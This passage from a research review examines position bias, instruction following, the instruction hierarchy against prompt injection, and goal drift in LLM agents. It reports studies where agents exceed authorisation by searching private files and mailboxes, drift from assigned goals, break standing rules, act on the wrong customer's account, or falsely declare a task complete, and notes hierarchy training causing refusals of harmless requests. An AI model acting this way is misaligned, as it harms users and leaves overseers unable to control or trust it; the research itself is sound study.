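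*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) measured the two stages separately. It compared 7,000 shopping sessions, run with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort, with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the decline was smaller. They also inspected the listings in the middle least, which people did not. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to use one document among twenty.

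At the choice stage, position effects occurred mainly at lower reasoning effort. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle positions in every model that was less likely to choose items in the middle of the list. Wadi and Ma conclude that when people delegate their search to an agent, what a listing displays may matter more than its position.

The comparison with people is more realistic than a laboratory baseline, but less exact. Reading each extra listing takes a person time and patience, whereas an agent uses tokens that someone else has usually budgeted. The agent's developer therefore partly determines how far down a list it looks.

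Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. In ABxLab's fully matched pairs, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 showed no significant order effect, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, showed one of the largest. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that models optimised for reasoning can bring sensitivity to nudges down to human levels, but they do so inconsistently and use a substantial amount of computation. Wadi and Ma's result is more encouraging because they varied reasoning effort within each model, whereas comparing o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference between the two.

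### Why the direction differs between studies

ACES and ABxLab both tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In ACES, all three preferred the top row. In ABxLab, when ratings and prices were equal, all three preferred the product they viewed second. Since the models are the same, most of the difference must come from the tasks. Screenshots can't be the cause, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also preferred the first item when ACES gave them plain text.

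The most likely explanation is the timing of the comparison. An ACES agent receives eight products together and makes one decision about the whole set. An ABxLab agent reads a page, writes down its thoughts, switches tabs and reads the other page. When it decides, it has just read about the second product, while its opinion of the first comes from notes it wrote at an earlier step.

*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* gives this some support. In people, order effects depend partly on whether they update their judgement as the evidence arrives or only at the end. The study tested language models for the same pattern and found that many diverged from human behaviour. Newer models also had stronger position biases than their predecessors, so the problem may not fade by itself. However, the study tested judgements about evidence, so the effect of timing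 on shopping agents is still a hypothesis.

Yin and colleagues found that the quality of the options can also change the direction of the position effect, but that doesn't explain ABxLab's result. Models in Yin's tests tended to pick the first of two good options, so ABxLab's reasonably rated products should have done better when listed first.

An experiment could settle the question by showing the same pairs to the same models, once on a single page and once in separate tabs. Until then, we can't assume that ranking first is an advantage with every agent. In the road safety case, a report on junctions that is ranked first might gain if the agent receives all five passages together, but lose if the agent opens the reports one at a time, starting with that one.

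### What the buyer's instructions changed

In the main ACES experiment the buyer stated no preferences, so the position effects described so far are changes in what the agents choose by default. Allouah and colleagues also tested specific requests. They asked for a product within a budget, in a given colour or from a given brand, and exactly one of the eight products qualified. That product was placed at random, so the agent's favoured position usually held a product that didn't meet the request.

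GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never chose wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes on budget or brand but failed on colour 3.8% of the time. Position didn't make these agents violate a requirement they could check directly against the page.

The same agents performed worse without an instruction. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better one 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15.1% of the time. When one listing was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in 9.3% of trials. In these tests, the models sometimes identified the better offer but dismissed it, for instance as a display error.

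Adding a sentence that told the agents not to let a product's position influence their choice had little effect. The top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would still choose the top-left one 35.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Models may not be able to follow this instruction well, because correcting for the effect of position would require an estimate of that effect.

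An instruction about what the buyer wants works differently because it gives the agent something to look for. Cherep and colleagues tested this by giving six models short user profiles. When the profile said that the user highly values expert recommendations, the agents followed the nudges almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating. When it said that the user doesn't trust experts, the nudges had almost no effect. Profiles about price and ratings also made the agents give less weight to cues that competed with the stated preference.

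An agent that treats one stated preference as the only thing that matters can serve its user badly, since a person on a tight budget may still care whether the product works. The reported results for these profiles cover price, rating and nudges but not viewing order, so they can't show whether a stated preference also weakens the agent's bias toward the second tab.

In another ACES condition, the prompt told the agent to ignore position and said the user was price sensitive, but position still affected its choices. With eight identical products, GPT-4.1 still chose the top-left one 26% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected from an even split. Allouah and colleagues conclude that prompts alone won't remove the bias and that shops or agents will need design changes.

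But position matters most when the products are identical, which is also when choosing by position harms the buyer least. The price-sensitive prompt changed the price coefficients far more than the position coefficients, and the ratio of the two gives the extra price a model would accept for a product in a better row. In September, GPT-4.1 would accept a 97% higher price for a product in the top row with the ordinary prompt, but only 7% with the price-sensitive prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4 the premium fell from 105% to 11%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to slightly preferring the bottom row. The Overall Pick label lost nearly all its influence on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the text list, Claude Sonnet 4 would still accept a 20% higher price for the first product than for the last, down from 118%, while GPT-4.1 no longer showed a measurable preference between the two positions.

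## When explicit instructions compete with prominence

Telling a shopping agent that its buyer was price sensitive weakened the effect of a product's position far more than telling it to ignore position did. Only the first instruction gives the agent a reason to pick one product over another.

Instructions vary in how much they decide. The council might say nothing about which road safety measures to study. It might state a soft preference, which gives one consideration more weight, or name a priority, which identifies the item to handle first. A hard constraint rules out some options. An instruction to disregard ranking concerns the list's order and doesn't favour any item on it.

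On one view, an agent weighs an instruction that favors one item against the prominence of another, so a strong enough prominence cue could override even a clear instruction. On the other view, the agent follows the instruction wherever it applies, and prominence influences only the choices the instruction leaves open.

| Instruction | Example | If prominence competes | If prominence fills gaps |
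|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Advise us on road safety" | Position decides many close choices | Position decides many close choices |
| Soft preference | "We care most about quick results" | Position has less effect on every choice | Position matters only among options that are about equally quick |
| Named priority | "Read the junction report first" | The agent obeys less often when the report is in a bad position | The report's position makes no difference |
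| Hard constraint | "No new cameras" | Prominent camera proposals sometimes get through | They don't get through if the agent can recognise them |
| Order to disregard ranking | "Ignore the order of the results" | Position has somewhat less effect | Position keeps most of its effect, because the choice is still open |

Someone who expects agents simply to do as they are told would predict something else for the last row, namely that position stops mattering.

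The shopping experiments cover two of these cases. Agents obeyed hard constraints almost every time, and a soft preference for low prices removed most of the extra they would pay for a better-placed item. These results mostly fit the gap-filling view. An instruction that names a priority distinguishes the two views more clearly, because an experimenter can put the named item in a good or bad position and count how often the agent obeys.

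### Two records and a plan

Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, ran this test on agents handling simulated customer requests about shop orders and flight bookings. They chose moments when the agent had two useful records to look up and could read either one first without changing anything. In one case, the records were two orders, one that the customer wanted to change and one that the customer wanted to cancel.

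The agent received a written plan that put one record (A) first, an otherwise identical plan that put the other record (B) first, or no plan. Each trial, or "decision window", ended when the agent read one of the records or stopped in another way, such as by replying to the customer without looking anything up.

To test the effect of prominence, the researchers made A and B the first and last records in the customer's list of orders or reservations. They then showed the list in either its original or reversed order, keeping everything else in the task the same. The 40 tasks, two list orders, three plan conditions, three models and three repeats produced 2,160 windows.

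The table gives the results in percentage points. The second column shows how much less often an agent with no plan read A first after the reversal. The last two columns show how much more often the agent read A first when its plan named A than when it named B.

| Task and model | Drop after reversal, no plan | Effect of the plan, original list | Effect of the plan, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|
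| Shop, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shop, GPT-5.4 Mini | 63.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shop, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.4 Mini | 63.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Without a plan, Luna read the shop's record A first in 96.7% of trials when A was at the top of the list and in none when it was at the bottom. With a plan, list order made almost no difference. An effect of 100 points means the agent always read A first when the plan named A and never when it named B.

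The gap-filling view predicts this result. Each figure rests on about 20 tasks run three times, so a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The competition view could also explain the result if a direct instruction weighs far more than a place in a short list. The experiment can't rule that out, but the difference matters little to a developer here, because naming the record was enough either way.

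### Why deleting an instruction is a poor test

Deleting an agent's plan can be a misleading way to test whether the agent follows it, as Li and colleagues show in a larger experiment with 160 tasks. In the shop tasks, Luna read A first in 90.89% of trials with the plan that named A, 84.90% with no plan, and 0.26% with the plan that named B. Deleting the A plan lowered the rate by only about 6 points, which could suggest that the plan hardly mattered, but replacing it with the B plan lowered the rate by about 91 points.

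The two results fit together exactly. Let $p(P_A)$, $p(P_B)$ and $p(\varnothing)$ be the probabilities of reading A first with the A plan, the B plan and no plan. The effect of switching plans is

$$D=p(P_A)-p(P_B).$$

Adding and subtracting $p(\varnothing)$ splits this into two parts:

$$D=\underbrace{p(P_A)-p(\varnothing)}_{R}+\underbrace{p(\varnothing)-p(P_B)}_{G}$$

Here $R$ is what the A plan adds to the default, and $G$ is how far the B plan pulls the agent away from it. For Luna in the shop tasks,

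$$90.63=5.99+84.64.$$

$R$ could not have exceeded 15.10, because the agent already read A first 84.90% of the time. The researchers use the term "default trap" for taking a small $R$ as a sign that the agent would ignore other instructions.

The identity $D=R+G$ holds by arithmetic, whatever the numbers are. The experiment shows that one part can be much larger than the other, and that a ranker can change which part is large. When the researchers reversed the list in the shop tasks, $R$ for Luna's A plan rose from 3.3 to 100.0 points, although the plan and the records were the same.

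The same problem could arise with the council's agent. If the ranker puts junctions at the top and the council asks for junctions, the agent's compliance is little evidence of whether it is following the ranking or the instruction. A useful test needs an instruction that conflicts with the ranking.

### Reading order and final results

The plans had several advantages over a typical instruction. They named the target, so the agent only had to find it. They came in the developer message, which an application's builder uses to instruct the model. They also stayed in view for the whole trial, whereas instructions can have less influence as a run gets longer.

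In a separate experiment, a single sentence naming the priority, without a full plan, produced effects of 86.7 to 100 points on the same measure in the shop and airline tasks. Effects were weaker on AgentDojo, a set of travel, messaging, office and banking tasks. There, switching plans changed which record Luna and Mini read first by 67 to 69 points in the larger experiment, and by only 35 points for Gemini in a later run. In one hotel task, Luna looked up prices first even when the plan put ratings first. A model can therefore ignore a named priority for reasons unrelated to list order.

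The plans also controlled very little. Both records were useful, so the agent lost nothing by reading one before the other. In 1,080 further runs, the researchers let the agents finish their tasks. In the shop and airline tasks, the plans again shifted what the agents read first by 82 to 100 points. But success rates with a plan were between 6.7 points lower and 5.1 points higher than those without one, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini followed the airline plans perfectly and completed 30.8% of tasks with no plan, 30.8% with the A plan and 33.3% with the B plan.

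This suggests that list order's strong influence on what an agent reads first may often be harmless too, though the researchers did not run full tasks with reversed lists. The council's agent loses little if it reads about cameras first and then about junctions, but the order does harm if the agent stops reading after the cameras.

The experiment shows that naming a priority can set an agent's working priority, in the sense used in the road safety case, even when a list makes another option more prominent. It doesn't test whether prominence can displace an assigned goal, because both records served the customer's request equally well. The plans also required no judgement, because the agent only had to match a name.

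### When the request fits two records

An instruction can also be less specific than it seems. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" identifies a single target only if there is exactly one such reservation. If there are two, the agent should find out which one the user means, but whether it knows there are two depends on what its search returns.

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 requests of this kind, most for actions the agent couldn't undo. They ran 36 models from many companies and, in some conditions, three of the newest. The table shows how often the agents went ahead.

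| What the search returned | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two; the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
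| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When nothing revealed the second reservation, all the models acted about as often as when there was only one. It would be unfair to call this disobedience. The earlier models' behavior is harder to excuse when the count showed that a second reservation existed. One more search would have shown it to them, but they still acted on the visible one more than half the time. Most of them could report the count correctly when asked.

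Among the 18 earlier models that reliably acted on a single record, showing both records instead of one record and a count reduced how often they acted from 65% to 24%. Both formats reveal that two reservations match, so the difference comes mostly from whether the second one is visible, although the full list also gives the agent details it can use to ask a sensible question. The newest models opened the second record every time they saw a count, and never acted.

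A false claim from the user could make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues added a sentence in which the user said there was only one such reservation, while the search still counted two. The same 18 models then acted on the record in view 78% of the time, up from 65%.

A false claim about the record itself had the opposite effect. In one task from another set, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record counted one item. The 27 models that reliably acted when such claims were true went ahead in 28% of cases when the claims were false, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier models check a claim against the record they are about to change, but trust claims about other records unless those records are visible. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.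 The newest models held back in both sets.

### A customer with the same name

In a retail test, researchers gave customers in a simulated shop a namesake with the same postal code. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match. Thirteen of the earlier models changed the wrong person's account in 23% of conversations when the namesake came first in the shop's records, but never when the real customer did. Two of the newest models, tested on fewer tasks, also changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five with the namesake first.

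The order of the two records mattered this much because the tool returned only the first. As with the fifth and sixth search results, order determined which one the agent saw. A tool that asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched removed the problem for users who knew their address. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with this tool, about the same as when the customer had no namesake.

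Could a better instruction have done the same job? Zhao and colleagues prove that sometimes none can. Imagine two worlds, one with a single matching reservation and one with two, in which every search the agent may run returns the same results. The agent picks its first step from what it has read so far, which is the same in both worlds, so each possible step is equally likely in both. It then gets the same results back, and the same holds for its second step, and so on. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the probabilities that it acts before asking the user anything, then

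$$\alpha_1(\pi)=\alpha_2(\pi)$$

for any policy $\pi$, which includes the model and its prompt. An extra sentence in the prompt can make the agent more cautious in both worlds or in neither.

The researchers tried a sentence telling the agents to ask if a description fitted more than one record or if a record contradicted the user. When the search showed a count of two, the rate of acting fell from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 earlier models also became reluctant to act when only one record existed, and only 7 used the instruction selectively. When the second record was completely hidden, no model's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points between cases with one record and cases with two, as the proof implies.

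An instruction can override the order in which an agent sees results, but it can't supply results the ranker has left out. The council's agent is usually better off than the proof assumes, because it can run another search and may find the evidence on junctions. An instruction to search more widely would therefore help it, unless every search it could run returned the same five passages.

### Telling a model to ignore the order

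An instruction to ignore ranking has a different weakness. Although the instruction is clear and the agent can see all the items, the instruction doesn't identify any particular one. In the shopping experiments, such an instruction reduced the effect of position only modestly, and two later studies of other tasks found little or no benefit.

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a small Llama model to rank 25 films for a user, then moved one film through every place in the input. The film's average rank in the output varied by 3.09 places depending on where it had been in the input. They tried five ways of telling the model to ignore the order, including a plain command, a set of numbered rules and a role as a "position-invariant" ranker, but the variation stayed between 2.93 and 3.20 places.

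This is weak evidence about large agents because the model had three billion parameters and was trained for one narrow job. The ranking came from the probabilities the model assigned to each film's text, so the model never wrote an answer and had no opportunity to reason step by step, although one of the five prompts told it to.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked larger models to choose the better of two answers. They measured how often a model gave the same verdict when the answers swapped places, and tested whether a warning about position bias helped. For comparison, they gave a similar warning about false authority in a test where the wrong answer carried invented citations.

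| Model | Same verdict in both orders, without and with warning | Correct despite fake citations, without and with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% → 85.6% | 78.8% → 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% → 83.9% | 71.2% → 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% → 86.4% | 51.0% → 74.8% |

The warning about citations worked well for all three models, so they can act on a warning about bias. The warning about position helped two of them a little and didn't help Claude, probably because a citation is text that the model can find and discount, while position adds no text and only makes the model rate one of the answers slightly higher. Asking the models to review their own verdicts for position bias raised consistency to 91.8% for Claude and 87.8% for Gemma, but lowered it slightly for gpt-oss-120b.

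These results suggest that a model follows an instruction about ranking less reliably than one that only requires finding a target.

### Ranking instructions by their source

Developers already train models to resist some of the text they retrieve. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models were vulnerable to prompt injection because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They proposed a fixed order of authority, with system messages first, then the user, then third-party content such as web pages. A model should follow lower-ranking instructions that are consistent with higher-ranking ones, and ignore or refuse the rest.

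"The Instruction Hierarchy" trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which lower-priority instructions were either compatible with higher-priority ones or in conflict with them. For compatible instructions, it split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different priority levels, and rewarded the answer that the whole request would have produced. For conflicting instructions, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. The paper treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. The trained model was much harder to attack, even with some methods absent from its training, but it also refused some harmless requests.

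Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested how well such hierarchies worked in practice. They gave six models from 2024 simple conflicts, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. The models followed 75% to 91% of such constraints when there was no conflict, but when the two messages conflicted, they obeyed the system message 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model.

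The models' defaults influenced which instruction they followed. All six favoured lower case over capitals and answers of at least ten sentences over answers of fewer than five, and these preferences often overrode the official order of authority. This is better evidence for the competition view than anything in *The Default Trap*, since here a default did override an explicit instruction. But the models faced two explicit instructions instead of an instruction and a ranking, and the user's constraint always came last, which may have made the models more likely to follow it. Naming the target helped again, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's obedience rose from 20% to about 77% when Geng and colleagues labelled the constraints and stated which one had priority.

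Training has improved since then. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against another model that kept generating new conflicting messages. System messages now had the most authority, followed by developer, user and tool messages. The model's average score for following this order across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. People paid to break the model succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary chat.

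Other researchers have refined the hierarchy. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the training to five levels, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a priority number to each instruction, which allows any number of levels. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses Geng and colleagues' conflicting instructions as a test. All of this work concerns conflicts between instructions.

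### Content that commands nothing

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy precisely enough to show why it doesn't cover rankings. Start with the set of all possible responses, $B_0$. Each source, from the highest authority to the lowest, can specify a set of acceptable responses, $C_i$. The model keeps the responses that satisfy both the earlier sources and the new one, if there are any, and otherwise ignores the new source:

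$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if this set is not empty}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the council's instructions allow the model to recommend cameras, junctions, or a mixture of the two, but a web page contains a hidden command to recommend a new car park. None of the three options satisfies that command, so the model ignores it, as the hierarchy is designed to ensure.

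Now suppose the search returns five sound passages about cameras. They contain no instruction, so $C_i$ is the set of all responses, and all three recommendations remain. The rule doesn't determine which of them the model should choose, so the model follows its default, which the passages can shift. A model could get a perfect score on every test of the hierarchy and still recommend cameras whenever the ranker returned those five passages.

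The training method doesn't carry over to search results either. Wallace and colleagues taught their model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. If a developer trained an agent to answer as if it had never seen its search results, searching would be pointless. The agent has to learn from what the passages report without treating the selection as a fair sample, and training it to follow some sources over others doesn't teach it to do that.

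The hierarchy does give weight to the developer's explicit instructions. Li and colleagues put their plans in the developer message, and the plans overrode the order of the list. But to counter a one-sided ranking this way, the council would have to know in advance to name junctions. A more practical instruction might require the agent to examine at least two kinds of measure and estimate the lives saved per euro for each. That would specify how the agent compares the options without choosing one in advance, but neither Li and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested such an instruction.

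## Long exposure: goal drift over many steps

Li and colleagues tested plans that only had to control one step, the choice of which record to read first. An agent that researches road safety all day takes hundreds of steps, and each one adds to the context for the next. *Goal drift* occurs when an agent's behaviour gradually departs from its assigned goal over such a long run. It is hard to catch because, according to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it emerges from actions that each look plausible on their own.

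### From feed to query to next feed

The following loop is an illustration with invented numbers. The council's agent reads a feed of ten posts, six about cameras and four about junctions. It opens mostly camera posts, adds camera prices to its to-do list and searches the platform for suppliers. The platform treats this activity as interest in cameras, so the next feed has seven camera posts. These posts are added to the agent's context, alongside its notes, and its next query is about camera maintenance.

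Let $d_t$ be the amount by which the share of camera posts in feed $t$ exceeds one half, and suppose each round multiplies it by a constant gain $g$:

$$d_{t+1}=g\,d_t$$

The first feed has $d_1=0.1$. If $g$ is 2, the next two feeds have seven and nine camera posts, and the fourth has only camera posts. If $g$ is 0.5, the tilt halves each time and the fourth feed is almost balanced. Small shifts therefore accumulate only if the agent's queries follow what it has read and the ranker follows the agent's queries, both strongly enough to keep $g$ above 1. Even then, the agent may still be pursuing its assigned goal of saving lives, but with working priorities that the loop has narrowed.

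Search logs give some evidence on the agent's half of the loop. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search engine. The researchers reran the queries to recover the results, then checked whether the new words in each query had appeared in earlier results from the same session. On average, 54% had. The figure was 78% when an agent narrowed its query, and agents broadened their queries in only 9% of moves. This fits the loop but doesn't establish it, because a query about speed cameras will share words with pages about speed cameras whether or not the agent read them.

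Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found contrary evidence in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They made research requests vaguer, for example by removing the place or the period, and gave them to three research agents. The media research concept of need for orientation would predict that an agent with less guidance relies more on its search results. The agents' queries drifted further from their starting point, but the share of new words that came from the results didn't rise, and for two agents it fell when the requests were vaguest. More of the words appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had retrieved, so they probably came from the model's training.

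Long searches can also become repetitive. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 runs of one research agent. All ten results of the first search were new to the agent, but from the eighth search onward only 3.9 were new on average. *Harness-Search* (2026) found that several search agents increasingly returned to the wording of their first query. An agent that keeps returning to enforcement would be about as unhelpful to the council as one that gradually drifts there.

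A change in an agent's queries doesn't always change its actions. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested agents that chose people to contact for a business while messages pressed them to reach more people. In all 15 runs, the agent wrote at least one query that dropped an authorised limit on whom to include, but it contacted someone outside the limit in only 2. With twice as many messages, it made such contacts in 4 of 15 runs when the instructions specified the purpose, and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague.

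### A fund manager with two goals

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured goal drift in a simulated trading firm. The agent manages a portfolio, and its system prompt assigns it a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, which represents three months, it receives new prices and buys or sells stocks. One group of stocks serves the emissions goal and another serves profit, so the agent's trades show which goal it is pursuing.

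The researchers tried to induce drift in two ways. In the first, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured the competing goal, such as a complaint from a pension fund about low returns. None of them directly told it to change its goal. In the second, called goal switching, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to notice when the fund reached that size.

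To score drift, they compared the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal, $\phi_e$, with the share in a run without pressure or switching, $\phi_b$:

$$GD=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e)$$

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission stocks in the ordinary run and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. A second score counts inaction, or profit stocks that the agent should have sold but kept. The formula sets negative differences to zero before the researchers average over 20 runs, so chance alone can produce a small positive score.

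The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, pressure produced drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other, nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have come from the agent interpreting an incomplete instruction, since a fund manager told to seek profit could reasonably assume that the clients' other concerns still counted.

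Goal switching caused drift even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs with switching, even after more than 90,000 tokens of profit-seeking in some of them, though it sometimes kept a few stocks it should have sold. At the end, the researchers asked the agents to state their goal. In the hardest setting, which combined switching with pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to profit, which looks more like a displaced goal than a change in working priority.

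### Why the agents drifted

Goal drift seems to depend on more than the system prompt getting further away as the context grows. To test the effect of distance, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The models then drifted much less in almost every case. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a compatible result from a simulated vending-machine business, where agents' breakdowns did not clearly correlate with the context filling up.

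Another possible cause of drift is that models imitate their own earlier behavior. To test this, the researchers restored the original user messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to do so again. However, an agent that copies random strings can't call the trading tools, so it receives the maximum drift score. The result therefore shows that models copy the form of their earlier replies, but not that they adopt a rival goal.

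In a third test, Arike and colleagues swapped the histories of two models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Sonnet bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued one by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences, and most of the correlations in the test with random strings, were not statistically significant. The researchers call their evidence for imitation only suggestive.

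Distance may matter more for some rules than for others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B obeyed the ban throughout. Mistral may have been imitating its earlier replies, which contained the incident number but no visible reminder of the ban, though the study didn't test this.

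### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading task with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They ran Claude and Gemini with and without extended reasoning. Over 30 steps of pressure, these newer models showed essentially no drift.

The researchers then gave each model the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from profit, and had the model continue for ten steps. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini mostly kept drifting. Claude and Gemini with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. When the inherited history included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to a drift score of zero within ten steps.

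In these last runs, most models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including existing holdings. In other runs, an unclear prompt was part of the problem. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt mentioned existing holdings.

How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy did not predict whether it would resist inheriting drift. When the system prompt and the user gave opposite goals, Qwen followed the system prompt more often than Gemini or the standard version of Claude, yet it was among the models most likely to inherit drift.

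Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to order a queue so that insured patients came before uninsured ones. Messages from administrators and deaths among the waiting patients pushed it to put the sickest first instead. The score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs that the agent put in the wrong order. After taking over a drifted queue from GPT-4o-mini, every newer model except Qwen largely recovered. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the emergency room wasn't easier in every test. Without an inherited history, Claude with reasoning and the standard version of Gemini drifted under pressure there, and after a temporary goal several models, including GPT-5-mini, drifted more than they had in the trading task. Each condition had only five runs, and the pressure test in the trading task relied on a single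 drifted history, so another history could give a different ranking of the models.

### Coding, office work and phones

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a standing rule and twelve tasks in a row, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. GPT-5 mini, told to favour speed over repeated security checks, followed the rule in every run at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. The models drifted towards security and privacy much more than away from them. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, because comments about data quality led it to stop anonymising user records.

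These comments were much more forceful than a search ranking. Some were commands not to put passwords in the code, which makes the experiment closer to prompt injection. A good engineer might also heed a security warning, but would normally raise it with whoever set the rule.

In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) placed hints in tool results that made an unauthorised next step look useful but contained no commands. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact record it needs, but also searches private customer files and a manager's mailbox. Across 648 tasks, the more capable of the 13 models exceeded their authorisation in 43% to 61% of runs. This was rarely necessary, since in 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without doing so.

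This is good evidence that a suggestive result can prompt an action, the first step in the loop. It is weaker evidence for accumulation, because most of the overstepping was collecting too much data early in the run. Cao and colleagues also designed the tasks to be tempting, so the percentages don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

There is less evidence on agents that operate screens. *AndroidReality* (2026) describes a small model that had to turn a phone's brightness to maximum. When a message notification appeared, the agent dismissed it, landed on the home screen and declared the task complete. In this single case, the agent seems to have lost its place rather than taken up another goal.

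### Memory as a ranking of the agent's past

An agent with a memory store can carry its earlier behaviour into new tasks, and a ranker determines which parts come back. The store typically compares the current task with each stored one, often by the cosine similarity that document retrievers use, and returns the *k* closest together with what the agent did. Recency can count as well. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, weight old feedback by

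$$w_i=\max(\text{sim}_i,0)\,\gamma^{a_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the record's age relative to the newest one retrieved and $\gamma$ is at most 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a record with a similarity of 0.8 from ten steps earlier has a weight of 0.28, and the newest record outranks it with a similarity of only 0.5. Their system uses these weights to decide how to use its memory, and a separate search retrieves the past episodes themselves.

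Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more closely a recalled task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled its old output. This alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks often have similar answers. But in a driving task, the researchers kept the recalled episodes and replaced the agent's old outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the agent had been copying its own mistakes.

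Storing those copies makes the problem worse. The table shows the task success rate of agents built on GPT-4o-mini under four rules for what to store.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything it does | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
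| What matches the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

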